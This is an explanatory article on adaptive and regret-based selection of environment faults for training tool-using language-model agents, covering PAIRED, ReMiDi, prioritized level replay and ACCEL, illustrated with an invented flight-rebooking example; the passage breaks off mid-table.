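# Adaptive and adversarial selection of environment faults for training AI agents

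## What are fault curricula, and what does adaptive selection change?

A fault curriculum is the changing sequence or distribution of faults that an AI agent meets during training, where a fault is a deliberate disturbance of the agent's environment. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools (such as a flight search, a database, or a payment service) and reading their results. In ordinary training the tools work, but under a fault curriculum some calls time out, some return stale or incomplete data, and occasionally a service becomes unavailable partway through the task.

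Researchers train agents on faults because agents that learn in clean environments cope badly with messy ones. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on customer-service, delivery and search tasks with and without disturbances, and found that disturbances lowered accuracy by an average of 20.8%. Disturbances in the tools hurt more than disturbances in the user's instructions. Because a success rate on a clean benchmark doesn't measure this weakness, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate measure called fault robustness, which is accuracy under injected timeouts and errors divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1.

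Training an agent with faults requires choosing which faults to use. Uniform randomization draws them from a fixed distribution, regardless of how the agent performs. Adaptive selection chooses faults based on the current agent's results. It takes more resources and can go wrong in more ways, so it is worth using only if it improves enough on uniform randomization to justify them.

### How an agent learns from its attempts

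A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the record of its steps. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal description. The environment has a hidden state, such as the contents of an airline's database, which the agent never sees directly. The agent receives observations, mostly tool responses, and chooses each action based on the history of its observations and actions. The policy, written π, maps this history to probabilities over next actions. In a language model, the network's weights determine the policy.

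Reinforcement learning adjusts those weights to increase the reward. Tool-using agents often receive a single reward at the end of an attempt, with no scores for individual steps. A program or a judging model inspects the final state of the environment and returns 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it is not.

A widespread method for learning from such sparse rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods train a second network to predict how well the agent ought to do, and then reward it for beating the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares rollouts of the same task with one another. The trainer samples a group of G rollouts, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and computes for each rollout an advantage

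Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. The update makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far one update can shift the probabilities. Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, the clever recovery and the pointless extra search alike.

Suppose two rollouts out of eight succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and the policy moves toward whatever the two successes did. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't move the policy. (Implementations add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Much of the case for choosing faults carefully is that it avoids running groups of rollouts like these.

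Faults also complicate the comparison between rollouts. If a group has four clean rollouts that all succeed and four rollouts under a fault, of which one succeeds, pooling all eight gives each success an advantage of +0.77. The clean rollouts then get credit merely for having met no fault. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing advantages separately for clean and disturbed rollouts, which gives the clean rollouts zero and the one success under the fault +1.73.

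### What a fault consists of

A fault has a type, a place (which tool or call it affects), a time (how far into the task it occurs), a severity and a duration. The testbed for studying recovery in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) has nine fault types. Each task specifies a tool, and optionally some text in the call's arguments, and the fault occurs on the first call that matches. A timeout, a network error or a locked database clears on retry half the time. The other six types, such as a missing file or a refused permission, never clear, so the agent has to find another way to do the task or report that it cannot finish.

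An agent may not encounter the fault that the trainer planned. In 118 of the 2,100 faulted baseline runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the targeted call, so the fault did not occur. In another 84 runs, a fault meant to truncate data fired on a response that it could not degrade. A curriculum that logs only the planned faults would count all of these runs as successes or failures under a fault.

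The taxonomy of Wang and colleagues is a useful reference for fault types because they drew it from logs of real user-agent interactions, annotating them by hand and counting what occurred often. Five of its ten types concern the user's instructions, such as contradictory requests or a drifting topic. The other five concern tools and are the relevant ones here. Wang and colleagues illustrate them with a baggage query for one reservation, for which the undisturbed tool returns economy class and one bag.

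| Type | What the tool returns | In the baggage query |
|---|---|---|
| Execution failure | No valid response | "Service unavailable", with error code 503 |
| Incomplete response | Data with parts missing | The bag count, without the cabin class |
| Erroneous output | Wrong facts | First class, three bags |
| Misleading signal | Correct data with a deceptive hint | One bag, and a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring more for free |
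| Redundant information | Correct data in clutter | One bag, among timestamps, a log number and a debug trace |

Published studies disagree about which of these faults are hardest. Among tool faults, Wang and colleagues found execution failures the most destructive and incomplete responses relatively mild. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench that intercepts and alters tool responses, gives nearly the reverse: averaged over five agent set-ups, the pass rate was between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 for each tool-execution fault, but between 4.2 and 5.2 for each data-quality fault. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents given truncated data asserted a false answer in 38.3% of runs, while agents refused a permission mostly admitted failure and reached a correct result only 6.6% of the time. The three groups used different agents, tasks and retry rules, which probably explains the disagreement. How hard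 a fault is depends on the agent and the workarounds available, so a trainer cannot rely on a single fixed ranking.

### The fault as a free parameter

The formal version needs only one addition to the usual picture. Chen and colleagues write the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a tuple

M = (S, A, O, T, R)

with states S, actions A, observations O, a transition function T that determines the next state and observation after each action, and a reward R. Let θ stand for the fault, that is, for one choice of type, place, time, severity and duration, with one special value for no fault. The environment then becomes

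M(θ) = (S, A, O, T_θ, R)

Only T depends on θ. A stale price changes what the agent observes, while a payment outage also changes what happens, because the charge never goes through. If a fault lasts several calls, the state has to include whether it is still active. The reward doesn't change, because the traveller wants the same thing whether or not the search tool is down. With a reward of 0 or 1, the expected reward is the agent's success rate under the fault, p(π, θ).

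The idea of leaving part of the environment unspecified and varying it comes from robotics. Controllers that learned in a simulator tended to fail on real machines, because no simulator matches the world exactly. Domain randomization varied the simulator's properties at random during training, in the hope that reality would look like one more variation. Chen and colleagues cite two 2017 papers as inspiration, one by Tobin and colleagues on moving neural networks from simulation to real robots, and one by Sadeghi and Levine on a flight controller trained without real images. In later reinforcement learning research, an algorithm chose the environments in response to the learner, an approach called unsupervised environment design (UED) because no human specifies each environment. Software engineers separately began introducing faults on purpose to test running systems, a practice called chaos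 engineering. *Alpha* (2026), a fault-injection harness for robot arms controlled by language models, is modeled on that practice.

In this notation, uniform randomization draws θ from a fixed distribution q, and the agent trains to maximize its average success rate over q. The name is slightly misleading, since q can give faults different probabilities as long as it doesn't change during training.

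Adaptive selection replaces q with a distribution qₖ that depends on the agent's results up to training round k. Chen and colleagues use a schedule that raises the share and difficulty of a kind of disturbance when the gap between clean and disturbed success rates falls below a threshold. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar schedule in the training of a 560-billion-parameter model. *SENTINEL* (2026) adapts the tasks themselves, building new ones from the current agent's failed trajectories instead of using a set fixed before training.

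Adversarial selection is the extreme form of adaptation. An adversary, which is a trained or prompted model that looks for the current agent's weaknesses, picks the θ that makes p(π, θ) as low as possible, and the agent trains against that choice:

max over π of min over θ of p(π, θ)

A fault generator can be harsh without being adaptive. Wang and colleagues tuned their generator's instructions until its disturbances did as much damage as possible to one strong reference model while leaving the task solvable. They then froze the instructions and used them for every agent. This suits a benchmark, where all agents should face the same test, but as a training method it would amount to uniform randomization over harsh faults.

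### An invented example

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to make later comparisons concrete. An agent has to rebook a cancelled flight, which takes 12 tool calls, from reading the old reservation to confirming the new one. A final check returns 1 if the traveller has a valid booking. The table lists five possible faults and gives, for each, the agent's success rate, the success rate of a stronger reference solver, and the chance that a group of eight rollouts by the agent contains at least one success and one failure. If the rollouts are independent and the agent's success rate is p, that chance is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

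| Fault | Agent | Reference solver | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: a timeout that one retry clears | 0.90 | 0.95 | 57% |
| F2: a search outage, with a partner search available | 0.45 | 0.90 | 99% |
| F3: a stale price | 0.20 | 0.70 | 83% |
| F4: payment down, with no alternative | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| F5: a duplicated field | 0.97 | 0.98 | 22% |

All of the five faults except F4 are solvable, meaning that some permitted sequence of actions still completes the task. Under F4, the reference solver does no better than the agent.

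If the trainer draws the five faults with equal probability, about 52% of groups are mixed. The other 48% produce no learning signal, and most of these come from F4 and F5. Drawing only F2 and F3 would raise the share of mixed groups to 91%, but these figures apply only to the current agent. Once the agent has learned to switch to the partner search and succeeds under F2 95% of the time, only 34% of F2 groups are mixed, so a distribution fixed at the start to favour F2 wastes most of its F2 groups. Adaptive selection is meant to shift training to other faults when this happens.

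This arithmetic overstates the benefit of adaptive selection in a few ways. It assumes the success rates are known, but a real trainer has to estimate them from rollouts, which cost money. It also counts a mixed group as useful even if the skill isn't worth having, and it ignores the risk that an agent that never sees F1 again may forget to retry. The benefit also depends on group size. Chen and colleagues run 64 rollouts per task, and a full group of 64 under F5 would be mixed 86% of the time, typically with about two failures. With that many rollouts, a poorly chosen but solvable fault usually still provides some useful training signal.

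F4 is useless for training at any group size. Yet a rule that ranked the five faults by how often the agent fails would put F4 first, and an adversary told only to minimize the agent's success rate would always choose it.

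## Why use regret instead of picking the most damaging fault?

The simplest adversary picks whatever makes the agent fail most often. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary of this kind. One network, the protagonist, controlled the robot's joints, while the adversary pushed the robot at fixed points such as the foot. The adversary's reward was the negative of the protagonist's, and the two took turns learning. In tests without pushing, the best policy from this training scored 5,854 on a two-legged walker, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training. On a running robot called the half-cheetah, the scores were 5,444 and 5,093. On a swimmer and a hopper, they were about equal. The adversarially trained policies also coped better with changes to the robot's mass or the friction of the ground.

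These results depended on limiting the adversary's force. Pinto and colleagues warned that very strong forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a related problem in which the adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, leading to overly aggressive disturbances. It proposes measuring damage relative to the size of the disturbance, so the adversary gains nothing by simply pushing harder.

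Limits on force don't carry over well to tool faults. In the flight example, F2 (the search outage) and F4 (the payment outage) are equally severe because each stops one service from responding. They differ only in whether a substitute exists, so a cap on severity would allow both or forbid both.

Once the adversary settles on F4, training stops, because the agent doesn't change and the adversary has no reason to choose another fault. Maximizing the worst-case success rate also doesn't favour a good agent over a useless one, because that rate is 0 for every possible agent as long as F4 is in the set.

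### Subtracting what was achievable

Regret corrects for this by comparing the agent with the best possible performance under the same fault:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of p(π′, θ) − p(π, θ)

Nobody knows the best achievable success rate exactly, so the reference solver has to stand in for it. Since the reference solver may not be the best possible, this gives a lower bound on the regret. For the five faults, the estimates are:

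- F1, the timeout: 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05
- F2, the search outage: 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45
- F3, the stale price: 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50
- F4, the payment outage: 0 − 0 = 0
- F5, the duplicated field: 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01

An adversary that maximizes regret picks F3, which has slightly higher regret than F2. It does not pick F4 because the reference solver also fails there, or F5 because the agent has very little room to improve.

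### How PAIRED works

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, turned this idea into a training algorithm called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). It has three learners. The protagonist is the agent that the trainer wants to improve, the adversary chooses the environment, and a second agent, the antagonist, provides the comparison. In terms of faults, one round goes as follows:

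1. The adversary proposes a fault θ.
2. The protagonist attempts the task several times under θ.
3. The antagonist attempts the same task several times under the same θ.
4. The trainer estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
5. The trainer updates all three by reinforcement learning. The adversary and the antagonist each receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

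The adversary gets no reward for choosing an impossible fault, because the antagonist would fail too and the regret would be zero. As the protagonist learns to handle one fault, the regret for that fault shrinks and the adversary has to look for another.

Dennis and colleagues also tried giving the two agents the ordinary task reward and rewarding only the adversary for regret. The agents then learned to solve more complex environments, probably because regret is a noisy reward that depends on the other agent's luck as well as an agent's own actions. With this variant, a language-model agent's training code also doesn't need to change.

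Taking the antagonist's best return has a large effect on the regret estimate when the reward is only 0 or 1. If at least one of the antagonist's rollouts succeeds, its best return is 1, and the estimate is 1 minus the protagonist's success rate. The table gives the expected estimates for the flight example, with the reference solver as antagonist and eight rollouts for each agent.

| Fault | Agent's failure rate | Regret against the reference solver | PAIRED's estimate |
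|---|---|---|---|
| F1: timeout | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| F2: search outage | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| F3: stale price | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| F4: payment outage | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| F5: duplicated field | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

PAIRED's estimate equals the failure rate for every fault except F4. With binary rewards, PAIRED therefore picks the most damaging fault among those the antagonist has solved at least once.

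Luck can also inflate the estimate. Suppose success under some fault depends on chance, and no agent can succeed with a probability above 1/8. An agent that already succeeds at that rate has zero true regret. But the antagonist has a 66% chance of at least one success in eight rollouts, so the expected estimate is 0.66 − 0.125, or about 0.53, almost as high as for F2. Faults that clear at random carry some of this risk, such as the timeouts that Kaynar and colleagues set to clear on half of retries.

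### What the theory guarantees

Dennis and colleagues proved that PAIRED yields a minimax-regret policy, meaning one whose largest regret over all environments is as small as possible:

min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ)

The proof assumes that the three learners have reached a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could do better by changing only its own policy. It also assumes that the antagonist and the adversary respond to the protagonist as well as a single player controlling both could. The proof doesn't show that training ever reaches such a state.

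If training does minimize the largest regret, the result is useful for tasks with a clear pass or fail. Suppose one policy reliably succeeds under every solvable fault. Its regret is zero under every fault, while a policy that always fails under a fault that others can reliably solve has a regret of 1 for that fault. Minimizing the largest regret therefore selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

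Worst-case return doesn't have this property, as Dennis and colleagues show with a small example. One policy scores 0 in each of two environments, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Ranking by worst-case return puts the first policy ahead, because 0 is more than −1, even though that policy never achieves anything. Averaging can also favor the wrong policy, as in another of their examples, where a score of 75 or more counts as success. A policy that scores 75 in all five environments ranks below one that scores 100 in four and 0 in the fifth, because the averages are 75 and 80.

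However, the argument against averaging is much weaker when the agent's reward is either 0 or 1. A policy that succeeds under every solvable fault also has the highest possible average reward, so sampling uniformly from the same faults has the same ideal solution. Regret may still help the agent reach that solution sooner, or reach it at all with limited training, but whether it does is an empirical question.

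### The maze and hopper experiments

In the main experiments by Dennis and colleagues, the adversary built mazes on a grid with 169 free squares by placing the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks. The agents saw only a small area around them. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random placement and with a worst-case adversary, which they made by removing the antagonist and rewarding the adversary for the protagonist's failures. They then tested the agents on unseen, hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts by each of five independently trained agents.

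| Training method | Success in the labyrinth | Success in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Worst-case adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |

On easier layouts the random method did about as well as PAIRED. PAIRED did better on the hard layouts, since randomly scattered blocks almost never form long corridors. A similar advantage with tool faults depends on the important faults being similarly rare under random sampling. A single timeout isn't rare, but a particular combination of an outage and stale data might be.

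The hopper experiment more closely resembles the work of Pinto and colleagues. An adversary applied extra torque to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot, and Dennis and colleagues raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 training iterations. Once the worst-case adversary reached full strength, it kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary had the same strength but left the task solvable, and the resulting policies performed better when mass and friction changed.

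### Where PAIRED breaks down

PAIRED's regret estimate is unreliable when its antagonist is weak. If the antagonist in the flight example always failed under the stale price, F3 would score zero, like the payment outage. The adversary would then never propose F3, even though a better solver succeeds 70% of the time. The theoretical guarantee also depends on the antagonist. For an equilibrium in which the antagonist and adversary don't coordinate, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which means little if the antagonist is poor.

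One remedy is to use more antagonists. Dennis and colleagues tried a population of agents, measuring regret against the best performer, and a version that needed less compute, with two agents that could swap roles. Both beat random placement and the worst-case adversary on the hard mazes, but did worse than the original PAIRED. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the antagonist could no longer coordinate with the adversary because it kept changing.

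The adversary also has a hard learning problem. It receives no reward until it has designed a whole environment and both agents have attempted it, and in practice it often settles on a narrow range of designs. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in detail. Dennis and colleagues had already found that the adversary's starting point matters a lot. When they let the adversary decide square by square what to place, the agents learned to solve mazes with paths only about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 in the standard version. The researchers suspected that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, where both agents fail and the regret gives the adversary nothing to learn from.

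This problem should be milder for tool faults, because a fault has about five settings, while a maze can have well over a hundred. But each evaluation takes more compute, since the agents have to complete entire tasks with many tool calls.

Mediratta and colleagues also found a case in which the protagonist fell behind and never recovered. In a car-racing simulator, the adversary found tracks early on that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. The protagonist learned nothing from them, so the regret stayed high and the adversary had no incentive to change its approach. The tracks became steadily simpler, yet after 5 million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive a plain round track that the antagonist found easy. This failure differs from picking F4 because the tasks were solvable and even easy.

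With several fixes, PAIRED matched or beat the leading methods of the time in mazes and car racing. One fix adds a bonus for variety to the learners' rewards, which keeps the adversary from settling on a few designs too early. Another replaces the learned adversary with random edits to existing environments, keeping those with high regret. For the racing problem, the protagonist also learns to imitate the antagonist, which has already solved the track.

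### Regret that the agent cannot reduce

Training the adversary better doesn't help if regret itself is misleading. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the goal is at the left or right end and the agent can't see which. Reaching the goal earns +1 and choosing the wrong end earns −1. An agent that knew the layout would always score +1, while one that has to guess averages 0, so the regret is 1 and no amount of training can reduce it. If the other mazes have a regret of at most 0.9, the adversary proposes the T-shaped mazes forever. The paper calls this regret stagnation.

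Tool faults can easily create the same situation. Suppose two faults both make a payment call time out. Under one, the charge went through and only the confirmation was lost, so paying again charges the traveller twice. Under the other, the charge never happened, so the agent has to pay again. If the agent sees the same error message in both cases and has no tool for checking the charge, it can only guess. Each fault is solvable by an agent that happens to follow the right rule for it, so an agent that guesses evenly has a regret of 0.50 under each. That ties with F3 in the flight example. As soon as the agent improves on F3, these two faults have the highest regret from then on. Choosing faults by learnability would not help, since learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

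Beukman and colleagues showed how selecting by regret can fail, using a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The adversary could show the agent the correct lever or hide it, and the rewards and penalties were ten times larger when it was hidden. A regret-based method with exact regret scores trained the agent almost entirely on the hidden version, where it could do no better than guess at random. The agent then failed even when the correct lever was visible. In a set of walking tasks, the adversary could also choose a level that ended with a question whose answer the agent could not know. The same regret-based method scored −50 on a four-legged robot called the ant, compared with 257 for the method Beukman and colleagues propose.

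Beukman and colleagues' method, ReMiDi, runs the regret game in stages. After enough training on the highest-regret environments, it freezes the agent's behaviour there. It then starts a new game over the remaining environments, excluding any that the agent cannot distinguish from the earlier ones. They prove that, at equilibrium, each stage keeps the original minimax-regret guarantee and never increases the worst regret among the environments still to be covered.

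ReMiDi would be hard to use for language-model agents because it needs to know which trajectories are possible in which environments. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly for their small environments, but nobody can enumerate the possible responses of a real booking service. It is easier to change the environment, for example by adding a tool that shows whether the charge went through. The agent can then learn the different action that each of the two timeouts requires.

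It is unclear how often stagnation happens outside such constructed cases. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce it, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that practical methods measure regret imperfectly, which makes them less likely to keep selecting the same environments.

### Convergence without assuming an equilibrium

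Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, address the assumption that training reaches an equilibrium. PAIRED's adversary is a neural network, and there is no general guarantee that gradient training of two opposed neural networks will settle down. Monette and colleagues replace the adversary's network with a list of probabilities y, one for each environment in a fixed collection. With s as the list of the agent's regrets in those environments, the objective becomes

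min over π of max over y of [ y · s(π) + αH(y) ]

Here y · s(π) is the average regret under the adversary's probabilities y, H(y) is the entropy of those probabilities, and α sets the weight of the entropy. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal. The entropy term gives the adversary a single best response to any agent, which makes the proof possible. In each iteration, the agent trains on environments drawn from y, and the adversary moves probability toward environments with higher regret. The adversary's learning rate is much larger than the agent's.

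For a fixed agent, the best y is proportional to exp(regret/α). With α = 0.1, the flight example gives 61% of the training to F3, 37% to F2 and less than 2% to the other three faults together. This seems more sensible than training only on F3, since the regrets of F2 and F3 differ by only 0.05, which would be hard to measure from a few rollouts.

Monette and colleagues prove that at some point during training the algorithm reaches a policy that small gradient steps can no longer noticeably improve. This guarantee is weaker than finding the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, and the policy it covers may not be the final one. The proof assumes a fixed, finite collection of environments and a policy that gives every action at least a small probability. They relaxed these assumptions in their experiments because following them strictly hurt performance.

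The method did better than earlier ones on two of three benchmarks. In the maze benchmark, where regret could be calculated exactly, the regret version was clearly the most robust on the hardest solvable mazes. The method had its largest advantage on XLand-Minigrid, a more varied set of grid tasks, but only when it used learnability instead of regret, a version the convergence proof doesn't cover.

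This design suits tool faults better than PAIRED's does, because a catalogue of faults is already a finite list. However, the algorithm scores every environment in the collection at every iteration, which takes little compute in a fast maze simulator but a lot when each score requires several long rollouts by a language model. Approximations to regret that need no second agent can reduce the compute, but they measure something slightly different.

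### What a language-model version would need

The most direct way to apply PAIRED to language models would be to train a second copy of the agent as the antagonist. That roughly doubles the number of rollouts and training updates, and the second copy may share the first one's weaknesses. A stronger, frozen model could serve as the antagonist instead. None of the PAIRED experiments described above used one, so the following is an untested proposal.

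Freezing the antagonist keeps its success rate under a given fault constant, so the trainer can measure it once and store the result. For 1,000 tasks with five faults each and eight rollouts per fault, this would take 40,000 rollouts, or 480,000 tool calls at 12 per rollout. If the trainer uses PAIRED's estimate, it can stop at the antagonist's first success, because more successes don't change the best return. With the reference solver's success rates, the five faults would then need about 13 rollouts per task on average instead of 40. Eight of those 13 would go to F4, since the solver never succeeds there. Storing results no longer helps if the adversary keeps inventing new faults, because each one needs new rollouts from the expensive antagonist.

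With a frozen antagonist, the minimax-regret result also no longer applies, because the antagonist can't adapt to the adversary's choices. Regret is then measured relative to one particular model, and any fault that this model can't handle still looks unsolvable.

A strong antagonist also creates the opposite problem. Suppose the agent never succeeds under some new fault and the reference solver succeeds 90% of the time. The regret is 0.90, higher than for any of the five faults in the example, yet every group of the agent's rollouts fails, so the agent learns nothing from GRPO. Training gets stuck, as it does on F4. According to Beukman and colleagues, Gur and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a regret-maximizing adversary can have an incentive to propose environments too difficult to learn from. In the original PAIRED, the antagonist starts out as unskilled as the protagonist, which keeps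 the early environments easy.

Dennis and colleagues argue that regret should favour the easiest task that the protagonist fails, but their argument relies on a bonus for speed. In their mazes, the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit). With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist earns 0.82 for finishing in 50 steps and 0.28 for finishing in 200. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the easier one therefore has the higher regret. If a final check returned only 0 or 1 instead, both mazes would have a regret of 1. A trainer could restore the preference for easier tasks by deducting a little for each tool call when calculating regret.

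When the agent fails every rollout but the frozen model succeeds, the trainer can also use the imitation method of Mediratta and colleagues, adding the frozen model's successful trajectory to the agent's training data. The compute-heavy reference runs would then provide demonstrations as well as a measure of regret.

### The nearest existing system

None of the systems surveyed in *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) selects ordinary tool faults by regret, judging by their descriptions. The systems that train an adversary against a language-model agent come from security research, and their adversaries produce malicious content, not timeouts or stale data. The adaptive schedule of Chen and colleagues covers ordinary disturbances, but it responds to the agent's own success rates and doesn't use a second solver.

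Hashmi and colleagues built the system closest to an adaptive fault curriculum. It trains a 4-billion-parameter web agent to fill in forms on pages that another language model simulates. In the first stage, training rewards a task generator for tasks that the agent completes about half the time. In the second stage, an adversary adds misleading content to one page per attempt, and the agent trains on a mix of clean tasks, new attacks and attacks from earlier rounds.

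The adversary's reward resembles regret, but it uses the agent's own undisturbed attempt as the comparison, so it needs no antagonist. The trainer takes attempts that succeeded without interference, replays each up to a chosen step, adds the adversary's content and lets the agent continue. The adversary earns credit only if the attempt now fails, which Hashmi and colleagues call a success flip. It therefore gets no credit for tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

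For ordinary faults, this reward would again favor those that make the task impossible. An agent that usually succeeds at rebooking the flight would fail every time under F4, the payment outage, so F4 would earn the highest possible score. A successful clean attempt shows only that the task was solvable before the fault was added. The risk is smaller with misleading content, since an agent can often ignore it and finish the task. But Hashmi and colleagues did not verify that tasks remained solvable, and they note that the simulator can remove controls that a task needs.

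Over the whole of training, the agent's completion rate on 150 test tasks rose from 74.9% to 81.3% without attacks, from 48.1% to 57.5% against the three adversaries from training, and from 23.0% to 30.7% against a stronger outside model. These are averages over repeated tests of one trained agent, and another language model judged success inside the simulator.

Hashmi and colleagues did not isolate the effect of any single component, so it is hard to say how much the adversary contributed, and the gains can't be attributed to its adaptation to the agent. About two-thirds of the improvement against the training adversaries (6.3 of 9.4 percentage points) came in the first stage, before the agent had trained on any attacks. But when the researchers skipped that stage, adversarial training still reached almost the same result under attack (57.0%), although completion without attacks was 4.7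 points lower.

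## Which faults are worth replaying?

A trainer can select faults adaptively without training an adversary. It draws faults at random, runs the agent under them, scores each fault by an estimate of how much the agent could still learn from it, and trains again on the highest-scoring faults. This avoids the hardest part of PAIRED, teaching a separate network to design useful environments. The result depends heavily on the score, and the most common scores are poor estimates of what an agent can learn.

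### Prioritized level replay

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) developed the method for computer games in which a program builds each level from a random seed. A level is one fixed setting of the environment, so for a tool-using agent it would be one task with one fault. Before each attempt, the algorithm decides at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one. The agent trains on the attempt either way, and the algorithm updates the level's score.

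The score needs a value network, the second network that GRPO drops. At each step t it predicts the return that the agent will go on to collect, written V(sₜ). The prediction error for one step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at that step and γ, usually just below 1, discounts later rewards. Adding up the errors from step t onward, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step, gives an estimate of how much better or worse the attempt went than predicted. The original score is the average absolute size of this sum over all steps.

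Jiang and colleagues expected large errors on levels at the edge of the agent's ability, where its results keep changing and the network's predictions lag behind. On a level far beyond its ability, the agent always fails, so the network learns to predict failure and its errors are small. The payment outage F4 would get a low score for the same reason.

The probability of replaying level i combines two distributions:

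P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i)

P_score depends only on the level's rank. In the simplest setting, the second-ranked level is half as likely as the first and the third-ranked a third as likely. Making the probability proportional to the score itself, or always replaying the top level, tended to work worse. P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the level was last played.

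The staleness term is needed because a score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level. Suppose F1, the timeout, ranks third among the five flight faults. Rank alone gives it 15% of replays. If F1 last came up 60 episodes ago and the other four faults came up 10 episodes ago, setting ρ = 0.3 raises its share to 28%. If the agent has since stopped retrying after timeouts, it will fail some of these replays, and F1's score can rise again. Without the staleness term, an outdated low score could keep F1 out of training for a long time.

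### Training only on screened levels

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, changed one step so that the agent's attempt at a new level produces a score but no policy update. In this robust version, the agent learns only from replayed levels.

The theory of minimax regret supports throwing away the training data from random levels. Training on random levels pushes the policy to do well on typical cases, possibly at the expense of rare hard ones. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share m of training uses replayed levels, the policy's largest regret at equilibrium is within 2(1 − m) of the lowest possible. With m = 0.5 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. With m = 0.95 the bound is 0.1, and with m = 1 it is zero.

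The proof assumes that replay picks the levels with the highest true regret, which a trainer normally cannot compute. The extra attempts also take time. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports that training in a robot-navigation simulator took 84 minutes for the robust version and 42 for the original. Discarding every first attempt would be harder to justify for a language-model agent, whose rollouts are long and expensive.

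### Editing the high scorers

Replay alone can only reuse levels that random sampling has found. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also edits replayed levels. After the agent trains on a level from the replay buffer, ACCEL makes a few small random changes to it, runs the agent on the edited level without updating the policy, and stores that level if its score is high enough. In the maze experiments, the levels began as empty rooms and gradually filled with walls. On unseen mazes, ACCEL's combined solve rate approached 100%, while robust replay without editing stayed below 80%.

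ACCEL assumes that a level close to a high-regret level probably has high regret too. This is plausible for a fault's severity, time and duration. Making a price 20 minutes stale instead of 15, for example, probably changes regret little. But changing the fault's place can turn F2, the search outage, into F4, the payment outage, which lowers regret from 0.45 to 0. ACCEL would reject F4 after scoring it, but the scoring would use rollouts, and with many such edits ACCEL would be little better than random search.

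### Two approximations of regret

The absolute prediction error measures surprise in either direction, which isn't regret. The 2021 paper by Jiang and colleagues therefore considers two other scores, which became standard. Positive value loss (PVL) counts only the steps from which the attempt went better than predicted:

PVL = (1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

Here T is the number of steps. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return that the agent has ever achieved on that level:

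MaxMC = (1/T) · Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

PVL and MaxMC are easy to calculate for a task with one final reward of 0 or 1 if γ and λ are set to 1. The inner sum in PVL is then the final reward minus the value network's prediction at step t. If the network always predicts the true success rate p, a success contributes 1 − p and a failure contributes nothing, so PVL averages p(1 − p). MaxMC equals the failure rate, 1 − p, once the agent has succeeded at least once. PAIRED's estimate is also 1 − p when the antagonist has solved the level.

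However, the value network receives only the agent's observations. Until the fault occurs, a rollout that will have a search outage looks the same as one that will have a duplicated field, so the network has to make the same prediction for both. The table shows the results if it always predicts 0.504, the average success rate across the five flight faults.

| Fault | Agent's success rate | PVL, accurate prediction | PVL, average prediction | MaxMC, accurate prediction | MaxMC, average prediction |
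|---|---|---|---|---|---|
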